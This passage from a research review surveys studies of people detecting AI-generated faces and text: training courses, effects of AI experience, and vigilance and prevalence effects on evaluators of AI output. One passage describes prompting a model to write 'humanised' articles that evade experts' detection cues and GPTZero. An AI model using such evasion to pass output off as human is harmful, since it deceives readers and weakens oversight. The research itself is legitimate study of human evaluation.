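Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The trained groups also took much longer over each face. Trained ordinary observers took 3.0 seconds, compared with 1.6 for untrained ones, and trained super-recognisers took 4.3 seconds, compared with 2.2. Some of the benefit may therefore come from looking longer. But looking longer is not enough by itself, since a second untrained group of ordinary ability took as long as the untrained super-recognisers and did no better than the first, faster group.

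Gray and colleagues expected training to help super-recognisers less than other people if their advantage came from already noticing artifacts. Training helped super-recognisers at least as much as everyone else, so their advantage probably comes from something else. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that suggests AI faces look unusually average and that super-recognisers seem to notice this.

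### How much the intelligence analysts gained

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave a longer course to 32 US government analysts. An expert spent 30 minutes going through 50 AI pictures and seven photographs, arranged by the five groups of artifacts from the website study. The analysts judged 40 pictures before the course and 40 after it, with no time limit, and spent an average of 27 seconds on each. The test pictures came from the website's collection, so the AI pictures were made with the versions of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly available in 2024.

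Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues split the pictures into two sets. One group of analysts saw set A before the course and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. This let the researchers compare accuracy on the same pictures with and without training. They report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72% (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4). They attribute most of this to real photographs, for which they report a gain of 14.2 points (interval 0.7 to 27.7). That would make the course unusual, since other courses have mainly improved the detection of AI pictures.

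But the 9 points does not measure the effect of training. The researchers' regression implies these averages:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72% | 68% |
| After training | 78% | 73% |
| Gain on the same pictures | 6 points | 5 points |

The first group's score rose one point, from 72% on set A to 73% on set B, and the second group's rose ten, from 68% on set B to 78% on set A. The reported 9 points is the difference between those two rises. Both groups took the course between their two tests, so its effect cancels out, and the difference shows only that set A was easier than set B. The effect of training is the average difference between trained and untrained scores on the same set, about 5.5 points (72% to 78% on set A and 68% to 73% on set B).

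The same correction changes how the gain in accuracy is split between AI pictures (about eight points) and photographs (about three). The paper's signal detection analysis, which averages over the two orders, is consistent with this split, as the criterion moved slightly towards answering "AI". The paper also reports gains of 9.2 points for analysts with no experience of digital forensics, 5.4 for those with less than a year and 2.0 for those with more than a year. These gains average 5.5 points, which is also consistent with the corrected figures.

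The course still worked, with no visible drop in accuracy on photographs. Participants always made their untrained judgments first, so practice could have contributed to the improvement, but people in other trials who took two tests without training in between hardly improved.

The share of the analysts' comments that mentioned anatomy fell from 58% before the course to 44% afterwards, while the share that mentioned functional flaws rose from 30% to 39%. This shift is uncertain because the analysts wrote fewer than half as many comments after the course. Functional flaws are a sensible thing to teach, because visitors to the website had been slow to find them and seldom mentioned them.

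### Tips, pictures and games

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of teaching in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Participants then judged ten AI pictures and five photographs. Some of the AI pictures had gone viral, and others came from Midjourney and DALL-E 3, an OpenAI generator released in 2023.

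| Teaching | AI pictures identified | Photographs identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% |
| Five written tips on artifacts | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| The same tips, each with an example picture | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| A game of finding the error in those pictures | 65.7% | 81.4% |
| Ten pictures with feedback but no tips | 60.0% | 84.3% |
| A paragraph on how image generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% |

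Only the two sets of tips significantly improved performance on AI pictures. The game used the same tips and pictures as the illustrated version but helped much less. Players had 30 seconds to click on the error in each picture, and may have concentrated on finding the spot instead of learning what kind of error it was. Feedback alone did not help, though ten pictures gave people fewer chances to learn than the 17 labelled pairs that helped Milička and colleagues' readers.

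Gray and colleagues describe another trial, from 2023, in which written advice did not significantly improve scores. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg used faces from StyleGAN2, released in 2020. Some participants read advice on artifacts once, some also got reminders, and some saw labelled AI faces instead. All three groups scored around 60%, compared with 51% for people with no training. Although this difference was not significant, the result is weak evidence that advice is useless, because the trained groups still scored about nine points higher. Advice may also plausibly work less well on portraits, since Geissler and colleagues' tips covered fingers, lettering, shadows and broken objects, and a close-up of a face may contain none of these.

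### Teaching overall impressions

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, found that people judged White AI faces to be human more often than real White faces. The usual explanation is that a generator trained on many faces tends to produce faces close to the average. Such faces look well proportioned and familiar, and people take these qualities as signs of a real person. On this account, people notice a real difference between AI and human faces but draw the wrong conclusion from it, as Milička and colleagues' participants did with readable prose.

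A course could use this by teaching people to reverse their judgments. The untrained ordinary observers in Gray and colleagues' first experiment had a d′ of −0.49. If each had given the opposite answer every time, their d′ would have been +0.49, much better than the −0.07 that other people scored after five minutes of training on artifacts.

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, built a course on this idea. They directed people's attention to the overall impression a face makes, without telling them how to use it. According to Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the course covered six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The AI faces came from StyleGAN3. All 45 participants improved on faces they had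 not trained on, their mean accuracy nearly doubled, and the best became almost perfect. Participants' confidence also began to match their accuracy. A separate control study, in which people took the test twice, showed that practice did not explain the gains. An online replication also succeeded. The training took under an hour, according to UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*.

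A near-doubling in accuracy partly reflects how low people's accuracy was to begin with. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it can double only if it starts at 50% or less, which is no better than guessing on a test with two possible answers.

Tina Seabrooke, Mansi Pattni and colleagues at the University of Southampton developed a similar course called DISCERN-AI, which they tested on StyleGAN2 faces. The university's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes three parts, which take 15 to 20 minutes in total. The first covers cues that people misinterpret. Proportionate and familiar faces are more likely to be AI, and memorable ones are more likely to be real. The second covers cues that people overlook, such as the polished quality of AI pictures. The third tells people to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which do not help. The university's project plan also had trainees practise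 on a mixture of real and AI faces and learn the right answer each time.

*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four preregistered experiments with 661 people. In all four, people scored below chance without the course and above chance after taking it, even though two of the experiments used a shortened version.

### Artifacts or overall impressions

Dawel and colleagues argue that training people to spot artifacts has proved largely ineffective, and that overall impressions may stay useful for longer because they reflect biases built into generative AI. Fraudsters can also discard any picture with a malformed ear or an extra tooth, but a face that is slightly too average has no obvious flaw for them to notice.

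The case against teaching artifacts is weaker for images other than portraits. The analysts' course and the illustrated tips both taught artifacts using pictures of whole scenes, and both improved detection. The two approaches are also hard to compare across trials, because DISCERN-AI took three or four times as long as Gray and colleagues' course and combined instruction with practice and feedback. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to equally long courses of each kind and test them all on the same faces.

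There is also some doubt about how general the overall impressions are. Gauthier (2026) compared faces from ChatGPT-4o with poor-quality webcam photographs in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, and argues that averageness is not enough to explain why AI faces look real. Whether an AI face seems more or less real than a photograph may depend on the photograph. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, most participants said they relied on skin texture, and very few mentioned symmetry or overall balance. These participants still classified faces better than people in an earlier study, perhaps because of the cues they used.

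Artifact training is closer to what evaluators of AI output need, even where it is less effective at exposing fake profiles. It teaches people to look for defects in the picture, such as a floating saucer or a hand with its thumb on the wrong side. The other approach teaches cues such as an unusually symmetrical face, which can suggest that a picture is fake but isn't a defect.

### Discernment or suspicion

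*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest example of a course that mostly made people more suspicious. In the study, 184 people judged 16 faces. Then 95 of them took a course while the other 89 could take a five-minute coffee break, and everyone judged 16 more faces. The course taught people to inspect a face for artifacts region by region, starting with the ears and eyes. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points in the trained group and 0.2 points in the other. After the course, the trained group was 2.8 points ahead, which was not significant (p = 0.08).

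That small gain was the net result of two large, opposite changes. Trained people identified 79% of the AI faces, up from 57%, but only 63% of the real ones, down from 78%. At these rates, training improves overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of the faces are AI-made, because below that share it adds more false alarms than correct detections.

Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, found a milder version of the same trade-off. Their 237 participants either studied artifacts, saw AI faces alongside real faces of people of the same race or sex, or did both. After one session, they correctly identified 71% of AI faces, up from 52%, but 59% of real ones, down from 64%.

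The table separates the change in sensitivity from the change in criterion (c). A negative change in c means people became more inclined to answer "AI".

| Course | Generator (year) | AI pictures identified | Real pictures identified | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | StyleGAN3 (2021) | 41% → 64% | about 63% in both | +0.71 | −0.34 |
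| Gray and colleagues, ordinary observers | StyleGAN3 (2021) | 31% → 51% | about 54% → 49% | +0.42 | −0.35 |
| Chen and colleagues, first session | StyleGAN2 (2020) and StyleGAN3 (2021) | 52% → 71% | 64% → 59% | +0.39 | −0.32 |
| Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues | Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Firefly (2024 versions) | up about 8 points | up about 3 points | +0.36 | −0.12 |
| Geissler and colleagues, illustrated tips | Mostly DALL-E 3 (2023) and Midjourney | 61% → 74% | 84% → 80% | +0.21 | −0.26 |
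| Rehman and colleagues | StyleGAN2 (2020) and a diffusion model | 57% → 79% | 78% → 63% | +0.20 | −0.53 |
| Geissler and colleagues, written tips | Mostly DALL-E 3 (2023) and Midjourney | 61% → 69% | 84% → 83% | +0.16 | −0.12 |

The changes for Gray and colleagues and for Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues come from their own averages of d′ and c. The other changes are rougher because they are calculated from each group's average hit and false-alarm rates. Gray and colleagues' figures for real faces are also estimates, calculated from average d′ and c.

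Every course in the table raised sensitivity and made people readier to say "AI". Rehman and colleagues' course changed the criterion far more than it changed sensitivity. The illustrated tips beat the written ones by 5.5 points on AI pictures but by only about 0.05 in d′, so the example pictures mostly increased people's readiness to call a picture fake.

Geissler and colleagues had planned to show that any loss of trust in real images was smaller than five points, but the result was inconclusive for all five courses. For the illustrated tips, the interval ran from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine, so a loss of more than five points could not be ruled out. These results don't support their claim that the courses maintained trust in real images.

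Some of the shift in criterion was useful, because untrained people in most of these trials leaned towards answering "real", and a neutral criterion gives the highest accuracy on a test where half the pictures are fake. Gray and colleagues' participants went from a clear lean towards "real" to almost none, while Rehman and colleagues' participants ended up leaning towards "AI".

The examples used in training may affect how much more often people mistake real pictures for AI-made ones afterward. In Chen and colleagues' trial, people who studied only artifacts never saw a real face during training. After a second session, their accuracy on real faces fell by another five points, to 54%, while the groups whose training included real faces lost about one point. The analysts' false alarms did not rise after their course, which included photographs with ordinary defects, such as compression and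 poor focus, to teach them that a defect does not prove a picture is AI-made.

The evidence suggests that the two courses on overall impressions improved discernment. The University of Southampton reports that DISCERN-AI raised hits and lowered false alarms, which a change of criterion alone can't do. A change of criterion also can't explain the near-perfect scores of Dawel and colleagues' best participants, if those scores cover real faces as well as AI ones.

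### Days and weeks later

Most of these trials tested people straight after training. Geissler and colleagues invited their participants back after two weeks, and 764 returned to judge new pictures. By then, none of the courses had a significant effect. The two groups that had read tips still led the untrained group by about five points on AI pictures, so the benefit may have shrunk instead of disappearing. The group given illustrated tips had initially led by 13 points.

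The effects of DISCERN-AI lasted longer. In the two experiments with a follow-up, people who had taken the shortened course still scored above chance after 20 days. Practice with feedback may have helped people remember the lesson better than reading did. The lesson may also be easier to remember because "the familiar-looking face is the fake" corrects a single old habit, whereas the tips gave people a list of things to check. But the two results were also measured differently. People can stay above chance after losing much of what they gained, and Geissler and colleagues' participants were well above chance even without training.

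### Whether training survives a new generator

The pictures in these trials come from generators dating from 2020 to 2024. The two courses with the most encouraging results used the oldest generators, but pictures from older generators are not necessarily easy to identify as fake. Rehman and colleagues' untrained participants caught only about a quarter of the StyleGAN2 faces but nearly 90% of those from a diffusion model, the type of generator that has since become standard. Kim and Kim's untrained participants did nearly as well on portraits from 2025 models.

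A generator's version number is also a poor guide to how hard its faces are to detect. Gray and colleagues suggest that people did worse in their trial than in earlier ones because it used StyleGAN3 faces instead of StyleGAN2 faces. Yet Chen and colleagues' participants found StyleGAN3 faces much easier, identifying 78% of them overall compared with 51% of StyleGAN2 faces. The StyleGAN2 faces in that trial came from a collection without obvious artifacts, so how strictly researchers select their pictures can matter more than which version made them.

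Chen and colleagues' trial also offers the best evidence on transfer, because all its training examples came from StyleGAN3 and half the AI faces in the test came from StyleGAN2. After one session, detection rose from about 36% to 59% on StyleGAN2 faces and from 68% to 84% on StyleGAN3 faces. d′, which accounts for the extra false alarms, rose by about 0.45 on StyleGAN2 and 0.40 on StyleGAN3. The skill therefore transferred almost completely, though only between two closely related generators, and from the newer to the older. The researchers conclude that it did not transfer well, since people still did worse on StyleGAN2 after training, but people had started much lower on those faces.

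Rehman and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their course raised d′ on StyleGAN2 faces from about 0.1 to 0.7 but left it at about 2.0 on diffusion faces. Participants detected a few more diffusion faces after the course, but no more than they would have if they had simply become more suspicious of all faces. The second half of the test had only four faces of each kind, so these results could be due to the particular faces used.

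Older research on blended photographs shows what might happen when a generator stops making the errors that a course teaches people to spot. Criminals can blend photographs of two people into one passport picture that passes for both. Gray and colleagues recount that Robertson and colleagues trained people to spot these blends by their blurred hair and jawlines, and the training worked. Kramer and colleagues then removed those errors, taught people to look for subtler signs such as smooth skin, and found no effect of training.

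Relying on overall impressions could fail in the same way if a new generator produced more distinctive faces. Amy Dawel told Australian National University that her team still has to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators. None of these trials tested people on a generator newer than the ones their course was built around, though any trained evaluator will soon have to judge output from newer ones.

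A course can teach a lesson that is wrong for the next generator. The DISCERN-AI course teaches people to ignore smooth skin, which is sound advice for StyleGAN2 faces. But in images from the diffusion models of 2024, waxy, plastic-looking skin is a useful warning sign, and the analysts learned to look for it. Someone who took the DISCERN-AI course and then judged images from those models would be ignoring one of the cues most likely to help.

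## Comparisons of frequent and infrequent AI users

Many people have used AI systems for months or years, much longer than the minutes or hours a training course lasts. To study the effect of this experience, researchers ask people how much they use AI and check whether frequent users judge its output better. In one study, five frequent users recognised AI-written articles almost perfectly, but larger studies found only a weak link between past exposure and accuracy, or none.

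### Five freelancers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to judge 300 English articles. Half came from eight American news outlets and magazines. For each of these articles, a language model wrote a counterpart from the same title and subtitle. The freelancers read one article at a time, said whether a person or an AI had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph. They had about a week for each batch of 60, judged 8 to 12 articles an hour, and never learned which of their answers were right.

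The study began with five freelancers whose experience with AI varied. Four scored close to chance on the first 60 articles, and the fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people like the fifth, all professional writers or editors who often used language models and had edited their output. These ten first judged five difficult articles, each of which at most two of the original freelancers had got right. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to judge the rest of the batch, and four of those five reached the required 54 out of 60. Those four and the original top scorer became the "experts" who judged all 300 articles.

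| AI-written articles | Caught by majority vote | Caught by the average expert | Caught by the weakest expert | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 87% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 95% | 87% | 4% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 79% | 17% | 3% |
| o1-pro, "humanised" | 100% | 74% | 0% | 7% |

The majority vote of the five experts was wrong about one article in 300, with no false alarms. The first row overstates how well the individual experts did, because most of them had qualified by doing well on those same articles. The other four rows don't have this problem.

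GPT-4o paraphrased each article by rewriting it sentence by sentence. The humanised articles were a harder test. To produce them, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guide, and told o1-pro to write articles that someone using the guide could not identify as AI-written. The detection program GPTZero caught only 47% of these articles.

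A vote corrects individual errors only if the voters tend to misjudge different articles. Given the experts' individual hit rates on the humanised articles, their vote would have caught about 97% of them if their errors had been independent. It caught all 30, so the experts seem to have rarely missed the same articles.

The four freelancers with little or no experience of AI writing flagged 57% of the GPT-4o articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, a d′ of roughly 0.1. Yet their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, only slightly below the experts' 4.4. Three of the four worked with text for a living, so professional experience with prose was not enough. The fourth used language models every day, but not for writing. Russell and colleagues conclude that using AI for writing is what matters, but their contrast with other kinds of frequent use is based on that one person.

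### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, pointing to words such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, grammar in 25%, originality in 24% and the quality of quotations in 22%. The inexperienced freelancers also looked at vocabulary, but treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but the AI writing was more grammatical.

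One clue was a systematic defect, the overuse of certain names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, often as an expert with a doctorate. A single quotation from Dr Emily Carter is unremarkable, but one of the expert readers noticed how often the name came up and used it to identify AI articles. The inexperienced freelancers read the same 19 GPT-4o articles containing these names and still scored near chance. Reading a batch without feedback can therefore reveal a pattern, but apparently only to readers with relevant experience.

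Experience could also mislead people. One expert caught 93% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude but only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none of the humanised ones. This expert took contractions, slang and words like "just" as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them freely. Another expert, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. Three other experts who were new to Claude caught at least 97% of its articles, so most of the skill carried over between models of the same period. All the models date from 2024, and the experts might do worse on newer ones.

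Only 7% of the explanations mentioned factual accuracy. Russell and colleagues did not investigate accuracy, so the experts' success doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong date or a misquoted statistic.

A second group of experienced evaluators did well on most texts but performed at about chance on others. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) had 19 language-model researchers and practitioners judge texts in their native languages. They averaged 88% across nine languages, though most of the texts came in pairs, which are easier, and some evaluators saw labelled examples first. They scored only 50% on single Arabic tweets and 51% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts. Wang and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human performance and tested nobody without experience, so their results can't show how much experience contributed.

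### Larger and less selected groups

Kim and Kim asked the 1,664 people who judged their portraits how often they were exposed to AI, from never to daily. Those with more exposure were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.25 among people using phones and 0.13 among people using computers. Confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers). Accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points per year on phones and 0.2 on computers.

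Older participants reported less exposure, so age may explain part of the link between exposure and accuracy. When Kim and Kim entered age, sex, confidence, attitudes and strategies into one model for phone users, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a rise of only 0.07 standard deviations in accuracy. Holding confidence constant may have removed part of the benefit of exposure, since exposure could make people better at the task and therefore more confident. Participants also rated themselves after the test, so those who found it easy may have given themselves higher ratings.

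Moeßner and Adel (2024), in *Human vs. AI*, showed 200 people, mostly recruited at universities, 20 photographs and 40 AI-generated images each. People with more experience of AI images tended to score higher. The clearest gap was between people who answered "once" and those who answered "sometimes", while regular experience seemed to add little beyond occasional experience. Moeßner and Adel suggest this means people can learn the skill, but they give no significance test for the pattern and cite two earlier studies that found no significant effect of experience.

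The study's scoring method, the F1 score, also favored people who flagged many images as AI-made. It combines the share of AI images a person flags with the share of that person's flags that are correct. Because two thirds of the images were AI-made, someone who flagged every image would have scored 0.80, not far below the participants' average of 0.86. The experienced participants may have been more willing to answer "AI" without being better at telling the images apart.

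Three studies of text found no benefit from exposure. Chein and colleagues measured how much people used social media, how often they shared posts and how often they checked their phones, and found that none of these was significantly related to d′. In an exploratory analysis, heavier users mistook more AI texts for human writing. Chein and colleagues suggest that time online may make AI text seem more human, but the same result would appear if heavier users were more willing to call any text human.

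Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, the journal version of their feedback experiment, that frequency of AI use did not predict accuracy with or without feedback. A moderate effect is still possible, because the confidence interval for the group without feedback includes both twice and half the odds of a correct answer for daily users compared with people who never use AI. The interval excludes anything close to the more than tenfold difference in odds between the two groups of freelancers.

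The third study, *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), asked 390 Japanese adults how often they used language models for writing, the kind of use that Russell and colleagues think matters. It found no reliable link with accuracy. But participants did barely better than chance, so there was little skill for use to explain. They rated seven AI-written comments on public policy and one human-written comment on a seven-point scale from "AI" to "human". The researchers counted the neutral midpoint as wrong, so someone who picked ratings at random would have been right 43% of the time. Participants were right 44% of the time on the AI comments and 45% on the human one.

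Zaitsu and colleagues also describe a contrary result from 2024, in which Silva and colleagues asked a medical journal's editorial board to tell AI-written essays from human ones. The board members found this difficult, but those who had used language models were more accurate.

### Longer texts and labelled practice

Text length may partly explain why the results conflict. Russell and colleagues' articles averaged between 600 and 820 words, compared with about 100 words for the Czech passages and about 50 for Chein and colleagues' news texts. A 50-word text has little room for signs such as repeated names and formulaic endings, so a frequent user who knows dozens of signs may find none. Even among their short texts, Chein and colleagues found that people judged longer AI texts more accurately.

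The kind of exposure also differed. People who use a model to write know which sentences came from it, read them closely and have a reason to fix whatever sounds wrong. People who scroll past AI-written posts seldom find out that AI wrote them. Russell and colleagues stress that their experts had no training or feedback. That is true of the experiment, but years of editing AI drafts provide thousands of examples whose origin the editor already knows. This is closer to the labelled practice that helped Milička and colleagues' readers than to judging without feedback. If so, people could learn a lot from editing AI drafts but would learn little from time online.

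None of the surveys tests this explanation properly. Zaitsu and colleagues asked about writing, but someone who pastes a model's draft into an email without reading it and someone who rewrites every line could both have answered "almost every day".

### Whether use produces the skill

Even a strong link between AI use and accuracy would not show that use improves accuracy. Skill may instead lead to use, if clients hire people with a good ear for prose to repair AI drafts. Other traits could lead to both. In Chein and colleagues' study, people who solved more nonverbal reasoning puzzles were clearly better at recognising AI text, and such people may also have taken up AI tools sooner.

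The experts in Russell and colleagues' study were also a selected group, since they had chosen work that involved AI and the researchers then kept only those who scored well. Six of the ten recruits who fitted the description in the paper's title did not qualify. They were not necessarily poor judges, since someone who gets 70% of such difficult articles right would still fail the five-article test nearly half the time. But the researchers tested most of them no further, so the study shows how good some frequent users are and provides little evidence about the typical one.

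The researchers did not search for talented infrequent users in the same way. Even if four in ten infrequent users would also have qualified, a sample of four would include none of them about 13% of the time. The contrast between the two groups is therefore suggestive, but a fair test would screen equally large groups of frequent and infrequent users and report everyone's scores.

A longitudinal study could provide stronger evidence by testing people before they start using AI for writing and again over the following months. If people improved after increasing their use, that would support the idea that use builds skill. If the best judges at the start went on to use AI most, it would be more likely that skill leads to use. Randomly offering some participants a writing assistant would separate the two explanations more clearly.

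Such a study would need logs of which models people used and whether they edited the output or only read it. Each test would need new items, some from a fixed set of older models and some from current ones, because improvements in the models could otherwise hide gains in skill. It would also need enough human-written items to show whether people had become better at telling AI text from human text or just more inclined to label text as AI-written.

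None of these studies followed the same people over time. Kim and Kim acknowledge that without longitudinal or repeated surveys, they can only infer that people are adapting to AI images. The two online games with synthetic voices came closer because they were played several years apart, but they had different players listening to different voices. A longitudinal study of people who evaluate AI output should also include planted errors of fact and reasoning.

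## Experiments on long sequences in which flaws are rare

In most of the experiments so far, about half the items were AI-made or wrong. An evaluator who checks a reasonably good AI system may see hundreds of sound outputs between one flawed output and the next. Psychologists have found three changes in people who do this kind of work. Their attention may fade, so that they take in less of each item. They may come to expect no flaws and demand more evidence before reporting one, which is called the prevalence effect (prevalence is the share of items that are flawed). Or their idea of what counts as a flaw may widen, so that they start to flag milder cases. All three can appear late in a long sequence, but they leave different traces:

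| Change | Misses | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention fades | More | The same or more | Falls |
| Prevalence effect | More | Fewer | About the same |
| Category widens | Fewer | More | About the same |

### Attention over a long session

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. They had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Sessions lasted two hours, and watchers missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half hour. Many later experiments found the same decline. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about language models that draws on this research, notes that people get worse at detecting signals as the signals become rarer and as the watch gets longer.

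A clock test alone can't separate those two causes. Watchers who expect frequent jumps learn during the first half hour that jumps are rare, so they may become more reluctant to report one even if their attention hasn't declined. To attribute missed jumps to declining attention, a researcher has to show that d′ fell, or that detection declined even though the watchers knew the true rate from the start.

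Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied a task closer to checking a machine's work. For about 90 minutes, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The marks were correct for the first 240 images, but in the last 80, five of the 24 defects had no marks. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

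This result doesn't show that detection falls over time. The students working after the robot had no unmarked defects to find until the last block, so their earlier performance is unknown. The students working alone showed no sign of a decline, finding about 80% of all defects over the session and 85% of the five in the last block. They sped up from about 19 seconds per image to 11, but the other group sped up too. Both groups kept uncovering around 90% of each image, using a small viewing window they moved with the mouse.

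Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners looked at the defects without properly taking them in, because they put less mental effort into a shared task. The rarity of missed defects could explain the gap equally well. People inspecting alone had a defect to find in about a quarter of the images, while the robot's partners went through 240 images without finding anything it had missed. The evidence for a gap is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because that value fits a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

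An earlier experiment by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, in which two people checked chemical products one after the other, did find a decline over time. When the second checkers saw that the first made almost no errors, they checked less and less often and missed more defects than people who worked alone. The circuit-board inspectors, by contrast, missed more defects even though they kept searching. A log of how long evaluators spend on each output would show when they skipped an inspection, but not when they inspected without paying attention.

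### More misses when flaws are rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to the prevalence effect in 2005. When they cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect in searches for weapons in luggage and tumours in X-rays, including among professionals.

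Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40–60% of displays contained a target with one in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the interval included zero. The direction of the change in criterion is hardly in doubt, but its true size is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

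Raising the criterion makes sense for an evaluator who wants to be right as often as possible. If p is the share of flawed items, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

For an evaluator with a d′ of 1.5, this gives:

| Share of items flawed | Best criterion (c) | Flaws missed | Sound items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 23% | 23% |
| 20% | 0.92 | 57% | 5% |
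| 10% | 1.46 | 76% | 1% |
| 1% | 3.06 | 99% | under 0.1% |

When 1% of outputs are flawed, this evaluator gets the most answers right by passing almost everything. A developer who pays evaluators for accuracy on such a sequence therefore rewards them for missing flaws. The formula weights a miss and a false alarm equally. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% prevalence returns to zero.

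Searchers can also miss a target because they stop looking too soon. Wolfe and colleagues distinguish between how much evidence people need to call something a target and how long they search before giving up, and rarity can affect both. An evaluator reading a long AI-written report could miss an error by accepting a doubtful sentence or by stopping before reaching the error.

### When the meaning of "flawed" widens

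*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people became more willing to call something a target as targets became rarer. Students saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% did not change how they judged the dots.

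The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common or asked them to judge consistently. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students reduced the effect but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, students' idea of blue narrowed.

The task in the last of the seven studies is the closest to judging AI-written text. Acting as members of an ethics board, 84 students approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments, each about 25 words long. At first a third of the proposals were unethical. For half the students, that share then fell to about 4%, and these students began to reject the kind of ambiguous proposals they had approved earlier.

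Levari and colleagues could not count the later answers as errors, because there is no objective standard for where blue begins or which borderline experiments are unethical. A safety tester who gets stricter as a system improves may even be doing something useful. But if the tester now flags replies that would have passed a year earlier, a developer who compares the tester's counts over time will underestimate how much the system has improved. The developer could correct for this by mixing some of last year's replies into this year's batch and checking whether the tester still gives them the same verdicts.

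### Which effect to expect

The prevalence effect and widening move the criterion in opposite directions, and which one occurs depends largely on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had 51 people judge 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each set, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they didn't, while d′ stayed about the same in both cases.

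Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people without feedback know only their own answers, so if they notice that they are saying "no" more and more often, they may suspect that they have become too strict. With feedback, they also see their errors. When targets are rare, most of these errors are false alarms, so people try to say "yes" less often.

People can also learn that flaws are rare without feedback, if someone tells them. How clearly people can tell right answers from wrong ones matters too. In Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals judged whether white blood cells were blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Nobody told them how common blasts were. When the share fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast" if they were getting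 feedback, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. Taken together, the experiments suggest this pattern:

| Conditions when flaws become rare | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Evaluators learn after each judgment whether they were right | More misses |
| No feedback, but evaluators know how rare the flaws are | More misses |
| No feedback, unknown rate, fairly clear standard | Little change |
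| No feedback, unknown rate, vague standard | Wider category |

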